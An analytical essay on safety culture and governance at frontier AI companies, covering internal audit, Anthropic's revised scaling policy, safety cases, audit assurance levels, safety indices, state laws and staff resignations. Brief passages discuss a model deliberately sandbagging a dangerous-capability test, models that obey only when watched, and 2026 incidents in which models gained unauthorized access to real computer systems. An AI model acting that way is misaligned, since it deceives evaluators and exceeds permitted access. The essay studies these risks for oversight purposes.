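- The second line advises the first and challenges it. It includes the risk management, legal and compliance teams, and a chief risk officer leads the risk management process.
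- The third line is internal audit, a team that checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors rather than to management.

The third line, internal audit, exists because non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that assessment. The auditor's report would be useful at an AI company that has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, because a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Judging from public information, the leading developers had no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit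 function, though Schuett acknowledges that they might have them without publicizing it.

The model is well known, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 percent said their organization followed it, but this figure excludes respondents who had never heard of it. Studies of internal audit alone are more encouraging, but one of them, which covered 37 German multinationals, found only that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The audits may have reassured these managers without reducing risk. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, although banks had already begun to use it.

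### One release decision

Suppose a company requires a costly security upgrade for any model that scores 60 percent or more on a set of hacking tasks. Two weeks before launch, its new model scores 57 percent. An engineer on the test team knows that the model had only an hour for each task and that it did noticeably better in an informal trial with more time. A full rerun would probably take the score above 60 percent and delay the launch by months.

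The first line is the research lead, who is responsible for both the risk and the launch. If the culture is weak, the engineer mentions the time limit over lunch, the lead says they will look at it for the next version, and the written report gives only the score. Nobody has lied, but the lead has chosen to put the schedule first, and the report doesn't mention that choice.

Second-line staff read the report and could ask how long the model had for each task. But critics whom Schuett cites have found that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and may not realize that they see only what it chooses to show them. The reviewer in this case also remembers that a colleague who held up the previous launch has since lost influence, and signs the report.

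Internal auditors review the launch some months later. They find the required test and signature, so they tell the board that the procedure works. They could have rerun the test, and Schuett wants auditors to scrutinize how a company evaluates its models. But in other industries, people complain that internal audit intervenes too late or sides with management. Schuett also suggests auditors as a contact for whistleblowers, so the engineer might have gone to them in confidence, but only if she trusted them to protect her and thought it would make a difference.

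All three lines relied on the same report, so a single omission made them all fail. They would have been more likely to catch an honest mistake, such as an error in adding up the score, because nobody would have had a reason to leave it uncorrected. A stricter procedure would also help. Campos and colleagues want evaluators to try as hard as an attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, which would have ruled out the one-hour limit. But no rule will cover every detail that an employee might notice and decide not to write down.

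In another version of the story, the staff are excellent but the model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The three lines would again receive a false score of 57 percent, and having candid employees would not correct it. Schuett takes this possibility seriously and suggests that auditors with enough technical skill test how well a model can deceive, which would require methods from alignment research.

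### Why a safety culture may not form by default

David Manheim argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that positions and procedures do little where people do not care about safety. Companies that do not care find ways around their rules, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards can help people act on their concern in companies that do care.

Manheim gives several reasons to expect that AI companies will not develop a safety culture unprompted. Such a culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which people in AI do not have. Workers pay more attention to a danger when they meet it often or when it could hurt them, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on someone else. Other industries reinforce good habits with checklists and drills, which are hard to design for an accident that has never happened. AI companies also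 inherit habits from academic research, where few people consider the harm their work might do, and from start-ups, which value speed. AI companies do not hire people for their interest in safety culture, and a culture is difficult to change once it has formed.

Manheim is somewhat too kind to other industries in saying that people at airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, unlike those at AI companies, understand that work stops if there is a safety problem. Boeing and its regulator kept the 737 MAX in the air after the first crash, and personal danger did not make the operators at Chernobyl careful enough. Academic habits may also have advantages, since high-reliability organizations depend on people who share odd results freely. Still, the point about exposure is strong, because an engineer who shortens a test, unlike a pilot who skips a check, is not on the plane and will probably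 never meet the person it harms.

In place of drills, Manheim suggests that companies regularly analyze future risks, invite people to attack their systems, and undergo audits. He thinks audits are most useful once a company has made safety culture a priority, so the companies that most need them will benefit least. An audit could still publicize that a company is unsafe, which might bring outside pressure on it.

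### The burden of proof

If a regulator acts only on evidence of danger, a company has little reason to look for it. Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", which would require the developer to show that it keeps each major risk below a limit the regulator sets. Under this rule, the one-hour time limit in the hacking test would count against the company, because a test that might underestimate the model's abilities does not show that the model is safe.

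The example limits range from 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power to 1 in 100,000 for AI systems that escape human control with catastrophic results. These figures are only illustrations, but they omit the time period, which matters a great deal because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day amounts to about 1 in 274 per year.

The developer would support its case with technical evidence about the model's behavior, internal workings and training. For instance, a company could mix ordinary models with models that obey only when they think someone is watching, and check whether its tools can tell the two kinds apart when their outputs are identical. Wasil and colleagues concede that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A strict regulator might therefore have to stop any company whose model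 was capable enough to be dangerous. Wasil and colleagues accept that development should cease when risks are unacceptable, and they quote a similar principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The developer would also present evidence about itself, including its information security, emergency plans and safety culture. For culture, Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA, which assesses nuclear plants through visits, documents, surveys, interviews and a review of past decisions. An AI company might have to earn a minimum score from independent assessors.

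This proposal goes further than the others because it would make culture part of the case for permission to operate. But nobody knows how to convert a culture score into a change in probability, so a regulator could not say whether a good score lowers a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Managers would also have a reason to coach their staff before the interviews once permission depended on the score. The review of past decisions seems the most reliable part, since a company cannot easily rehearse what it did two years earlier.

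### What companies adopted

AI companies adopted public safety policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier safety policies specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to publish theirs.

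The policies resemble the paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues later recommended. But Campos and colleagues found that the policies rarely drew on risk management research and lacked both numerical risk estimates and a systematic search for new risks, which is one of the first steps in the risk management cycle.

OpenAI's framework contains rules for the organization as well as the model. It appeared soon after several directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to resign. According to Schuett, it gives the new board a part in certain decisions and lets it overrule senior management. OpenAI also announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from different parts of the company, and Wasil and colleagues note that safety researchers can warn leaders by a faster route if a severe risk develops suddenly. These provisions address the problem of bad news not reaching the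 top. Whether they work depends on the information the board receives. Some former directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important facts from them, though Schuett advises caution about such reports.

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter level. The first version described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

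In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy worked as intended in some respects. It says the need to comply with ASL-3, whose safeguards it activated in May 2025, led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is assessing itself, but its account, in which staff treated the safeguards as a condition for launching, describes a plausible way for a written rule to affect a growing organization.

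### The pause pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that its tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The second reason is that governments had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety. The third is that a single company may be unable to provide some safeguards for future models. Anthropic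 cites a RAND report, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

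Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason for dropping a pause. Affirmative safety requires a company that can no longer show that the risk is low to stop or add safeguards, and Anthropic says it added safeguards in such cases. Its real complaint is that ambiguous results did not persuade anyone else to act.

The argument about competition is better, and Yudkowsky's reasoning and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues support it. But every company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make this argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. The argument also assumes that other developers would not slow down in response to a pause. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before finding out whether they would.

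In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any AI company worthless. A personal post by someone close to the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Both can be right. Anthropic may have kept to the text, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, but a promise to pause is supposed to hold despite competition.

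Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. An unusual amount of the roadmap concerns the organization itself. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. For the most advanced models, it recommends that the industry adopt controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive.

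Central records might have revealed the informal trial in the hacking example. But employees could also learn to keep their doubts out of writing, particularly if managers used the records to find someone to blame. The same monitoring system could help or harm a safety culture, depending on how people expect the company to use it.

### Safety cases

Version 3.0 calls for developers to give "a strong argument" that their models will not cause particular disasters. This comes close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model will not help anyone build a chemical weapon, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so a reader can see which part of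 the argument is weak. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in earlier policies.

Safety engineers have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, when they should follow a system from its first design until it goes out of service. Engineers base the case for an aircraft engine's safety on decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of that case. A developer that tests a finished model and finds no problem has shown much less. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before frontier training continues would address part of this criticism, because developers would have to begin the argument before the model was finished.

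Feakins and colleagues also criticize earlier work for implying that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that the more capable and less understandable a system is, the more it needs a safe organization around it. This is one of the clearest statements in the technical literature that advanced AI makes culture more important. Culture cannot make up for a model that deceives everyone, but people still have to write the safety case, and an organization with a weak culture will produce a persuasive one whether or not the model is safe, which engineers call "paper safety".

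The paper is less convincing on extinction. It has the same problem with infinite risk as Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation, and it proposes the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle lets a company stop adding safeguards when their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but no cost is disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an infinite loss. A regulator would still have to set a limit, as regulators do in aviation.

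### The model or the organization

Most of the measurements that companies have adopted are measurements of the model. Capability thresholds decide when a policy applies, and the evidence about safeguards usually comes from tests of filters or security. The organization appears mainly as a list of duties, such as informing the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks extended to a company's governance or to its compliance with its own safety policy. They compare three kinds of audit:

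| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, whether the tests are valid | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents, protection against theft | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, routes for warnings, who can stop a release or override a refusal | Slowly | Low |

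If these ratings are right, companies have concentrated on the most expensive audits with the shortest useful life. They have a reason to do so, because only tests of the model show directly what it can do. But the ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the claim that governance changes slowly looks doubtful. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect within 91 days, from 24 February to 26 May 2026, while Gomez and colleagues put the average time between major model releases at about 110 days. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but an auditor who checked compliance in March would have needed to reread the policy in April.

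A governance audit is also different from an assessment of culture. It can establish that the chief risk officer has the power to stop a launch, but not whether she would use it two weeks before the date, or whether an engineer would tell her about the one-hour limit. To find that out, auditors would need the incident records and staff interviews that Gomez and colleagues list as possible sources of information. The auditors could go through a year of safety findings, note which ones delayed a release, and ask what happened to the people who had raised the others.

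## Outside checks on safety culture: audits, ratings and law

Outsiders assessing a company's safety culture must estimate how its staff would behave in a situation that may not have come up yet. Nobody can observe this directly, so assessors in hazardous industries look for signs of it. The IAEA's method, which Wasil and colleagues recommend for AI companies, combines several kinds of evidence because each can mislead on its own.

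A survey can reach the whole staff and keep them anonymous, but it records only what people are willing to say. In an interview, an assessor can ask for details, such as when someone last stopped a job over a safety concern and how the managers reacted. She can also watch people at work, although they may take more care while she is there. Incident reports are the hardest to interpret, because a plant that files few of them may be safe or may have frightened its staff out of reporting. Comparing the sources helps. If managers describe an open culture but the anonymous survey shows fear and there are very few incident reports, fear is a likely explanation for the lack of reports.

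Boeing, which came to certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, had evidence of this kind before the crashes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The House committee's report dates this evidence to 2016, about two years before the first crash. The surveys had therefore detected the problem, but the public did not learn the results until after the second crash.

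### Survey scores and accident rates

Researchers usually say that such surveys measure safety climate, the staff's shared perception of how much their organization values safety. Climate is only part of culture, but it is easier to measure and to compare with accident records. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, found that better climate scores were associated with fewer injuries. Among the survey topics, the most robust predictor was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.

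The same analysis gives reasons for caution. Injuries predicted an organization's climate scores better than the scores predicted injuries, so part of the correlation probably arises because people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of their managers. Some questionnaires included items that did not really concern climate, which inflated the results. The scores also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Correlations in this field tend to be modest. A correlation of 0.3, for example, means the scores account for 9 percent of the variation in injuries.

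These findings suggest that a survey can detect something relevant to safety, but they transfer poorly to AI companies. The studies count injuries to workers, which are common enough to compare and happen to the people surveyed. An AI company's staff could work for years without an injury and still release a dangerous model. Researchers would need to compare survey scores with something that happens often at AI companies, such as skipped safety tests or faults found after release.

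### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI companies. Its 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at any frontier AI company as of January 2026. Most existing reviews tested models. In one of the most thorough, the testing organization METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, but even there most of the evidence concerned the models.

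Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor applies an accurate finding about one part to the whole. An auditor might approve the public product while a riskier internal model has wider permissions, or test a configuration that the company changes the following week. Auditors of culture could make the same mistake if they interviewed only the safety team, whose members may speak more freely than those of the product team.

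The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access to the organization | What the audit could still miss | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Organization chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
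| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
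| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, including inspections without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the later dates depended on large investments starting soon. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But it first lists safety culture assessment as a method at AAL-3, which the authors did not think anyone could carry out yet. A company could therefore pass the recommended near-term audit without a formal assessment of its safety culture.

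Auditors at the second level would still learn a good deal, because they interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. In the earlier example of the hacking test that gave a model only an hour for each task, auditors at the first level would probably see the score and the signature. At the second, they would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and might discover the time limit without help from the engineer who had doubts about it. At the third, they could search internal messages for those doubts, but she had mentioned them only over lunch, so they would have to interview her and have her trust.

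If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about what it is withholding. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as affirmative safety does. The approach would work for a missing decision record, but it is harder to apply when an employee chooses to say nothing.

### From pathological to generative

The proposal assesses culture using a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" through "reactive", "bureaucratic" and "proactive" to "generative". Several of these names come from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who classified organizations by how they treat information and the people who bring bad news. A pathological organization responds with blame and denial, while a generative one looks for latent conditions and situations that invite mistakes before they cause an accident.

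Suppose the engineer reports the time limit to her managers. A pathological company would treat her as the problem, while a reactive one would investigate only after a criminal had used the model. A bureaucratic company would confirm that the test had followed the written procedure and go ahead. A proactive company would repeat the test before the launch. A generative company would also look for other tests with the same flaw, and its managers would tell her colleagues how useful her report had been.

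The pathological company and the bureaucratic one could have the same signed test report, so to tell them apart, an auditor would need to ask what happened to the engineer.

Auditors can use the scale to describe a company's safety culture, but not yet to measure it. The scale appears in a footnote, without questions for staff or rules for deciding a company's level. Departments of the same company may also be at different levels, which a single rating would hide. The proposal suggests judging audits partly by whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would be a sensible test of the scale before anyone uses it to decide whether a company may release a model.

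### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders without confidential access can still grade companies on what they disclose. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Four of the indicators concern governance and accountability. In the summer 2025 edition, these four were the company's legal structure and mandate, whether it published its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy was, and how it had treated people who spoke up.

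| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's overall score was 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 half a year later, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The institute had also added indicators in the meantime. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss.

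The panel's recommendations are more informative about governance than its letter grades. The panel wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without top executives' agreement, and it wants that company to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. These comments concern formal authority, which outsiders can sometimes establish from documents.

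Documents can miss what a company does in practice, as Meta's case shows. The panel considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Outsiders had heard about this and could compare it with the policy, but the same policy would have looked better at a company where employees kept quiet.

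Grades also depend on whether a company answers the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not complete it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and all four received a D− or an F for governance. Failing to respond may be a fair reason to mark down a company's accountability, but it is weak evidence about whether its engineers report faults to one another. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection has some force for tests of deployed products but is weaker for whistleblowing, because employees of an open-model company may also have problems to report.

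Brundage and colleagues point out that the panelists probably draw on non-public knowledge of the companies as well as documents. This may make the grades more accurate, but readers cannot check it, and the institute publishes only averages. The pool of experts is also small. One panelist, David Krueger, coauthored both ARCHES and the affirmative safety proposal, and another, Robert Trager, coauthored *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but the overlap means that the index and the two proposals are not fully independent opinions about good governance.

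### Legal duties that reach the organization

A law can require a company to test its models without affecting how managers treat the people who run the tests. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, goes further. In its safety and security chapter, companies that sign promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples of evidence for one:

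- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to the staff.
- Employees can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who inform the authorities.

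This is close to what accident researchers mean by safety culture. But a company does not have to provide every kind of evidence on the list, and the code sets no minimum survey score. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signatories must also obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but these assess the model, and the company itself would usually supply the evidence about its culture.

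California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models. Their employers may not stop them from telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

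The quarterly rule should help bad news reach company leaders, but the protections are narrower than a good safety culture needs. They do not cover a product manager who overhears something alarming if her job does not include dealing with risk. To be protected, employees also need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken the law. High-reliability organizations want to hear about near misses and small oddities well below that threshold, but SB 53 leaves managers to encourage such reports.

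New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Reporting depends on safety culture, because a company may not learn of an incident if its staff keep quiet. Also in December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order intended to curb state AI laws. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it invites lawsuits that might overturn one.

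Other state measures deal with the auditing itself. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits. A yearly cycle would suit audits of culture better than audits of models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess culture once or twice a year, whereas leading companies replace their models every few months. California legislators introduced two bills on auditors in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, which would then gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The bills complement each other because protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier, so certifiers would need oversight.

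Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Unusually, all three provisions concern the organization rather than the model. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The external auditor could make the most difference, if the company cannot replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

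### Box-ticking and the auditors' answer

Critics of all these measures can reply that companies will improve their scores instead of their culture. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target pursue it and neglect its purpose. Managers might coach their staff for surveys and interviews, or open a reporting channel and fill it with trivial complaints. The figures would improve, but an engineer with doubts about a test would still keep them to herself.

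Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously, warning that rigid standards encourage box-ticking and flexible ones let companies shop for an auditor who will interpret them generously. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. Auditors would choose their own measures, keep some of them secret, and combine standard evidence with professional judgment. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work, for example by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation.

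Their model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board's inspectors have repeatedly criticized financial auditors for the same box-checking that critics fear in AI, so oversight has exposed the problem but not ended it. The public also tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. A good rating for safety culture could create the same false confidence.

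Auditors also have a financial reason not to offend the companies that pay them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to stop depending on payments from the companies they assess, but leave open whether insurers, regulators or an industry levy should pay instead.

They cite one of the few experiments on this question, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

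This evidence is stronger than any available on how audits affect AI companies, and it suggests that a company should not choose or pay its own auditor. But safety culture may be harder to audit than pollution, because a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, while a second interviewer may hear the same rehearsed answers as the first. Records of launches that a company delayed because an employee raised a concern would be harder to fake. Even so, a lack of such delays could mean either that the company had no serious problems or that employees had stopped raising them.

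## What staff testimony and the 2026 incidents show about the companies

Former employees can tell outsiders what an auditor might never hear, such as why nobody delayed a launch, and several have done so since 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of incidents in which their models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The testimony and these accounts are the most direct evidence available on how AI companies treat safety internally. They are limited because the former employees chose to speak and the companies supplied most of what outsiders know about the incidents.

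### Resignations before October 2026

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on controlling systems much more intelligent than people. He wrote that safety culture and safety procedures had come second to attractive products, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. Leike's complaint was about the organization, although his job depended on the premise of superintelligence. His case does not fit critics' claim that people who start from that premise overlook the organization.

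El Observador names twelve people who left their companies with public warnings, ten of them from OpenAI. Their reasons differ too much for the total to measure safety culture. Daniel Kokotajlo no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, objected to its agreement with the Pentagon, which is a dispute about how the technology should be used.

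Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026. He wrote that the world was in danger and that people constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but he named no decision, date or document that an investigator could follow up. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month and explained why in the *New York Times*. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she thought it would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Her complaint is more specific than Sharma's, but it concerns incentives, which could be a problem even at a company whose engineers reported every fault.

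Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic understood the situation and was trapped in a race to be first. His criticism of OpenAI is about culture, but his criticism of Anthropic is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure, and if he is right, a better culture at Anthropic would not have changed much. Neither company immediately answered questions about his resignation, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, though Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

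### Robinson's essay

The most useful testimony comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Outsiders who grade OpenAI rely heavily on documents like these.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error. The company calls this iterative deployment, in which it looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

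"Guarantees" is hardly an exaggeration, since a company that learns from faults in use needs some faults to happen. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage they do. Suppose that better safeguards halve the number of failures each year, but each failure does three times as much damage as those of the year before. The company would have fewer incidents each year and could reasonably feel that it was learning, but the total damage would rise by half every year.

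Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or preventing financial collapse. He supervised 12 safety reports, so he would probably have come across an aviation safety engineer if OpenAI had given one any influence over launches, though in a large company he could have missed one without that influence. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

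He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, as quoted in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. He instead blamed an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. In Reason's terms, this optimism is a latent condition. It does no harm while problems remain small, but it leaves the company unprepared for one that it cannot fix afterward.

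OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The Indian Express quotes a spokesperson's statement that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company did pause and hold back models that year, which partly supports the statement. But the published replies do not address Robinson's point about whom the company hires.

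When Robinson resigned, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had already left, and the company had just dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although nobody reported a connection with Robinson's departure. A company that works on dangerous technology has to enforce rules about secrets, so the dismissals could fit a good safety culture or a bad one, depending on what the remaining staff learned from them. If they concluded that sharing an alarming result with another team was risky, the dismissals made another accident more likely.

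### Employees who stayed

People who resign in protest are a biased sample of employees, because the most worried have the strongest reason to go. Their number is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree with them. Two companies with 1,000 employees each could both have five public resignations in a year, even if 10 percent of the staff were alarmed at the first and half at the second. This would happen if 5 percent of the alarmed employees resigned publicly at the first company but only 1 percent did at the second, perhaps because they would lose money or thought they could do more good inside.

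The bias can also hide problems, because some people leave quietly and others sign away their right to criticize the company. Readers hear only from people who refused to sign such an agreement, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, or who were never asked to.

Two people who still work at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The sources knew about the companies' internal debates, but they were anonymous and may not all have been employees.

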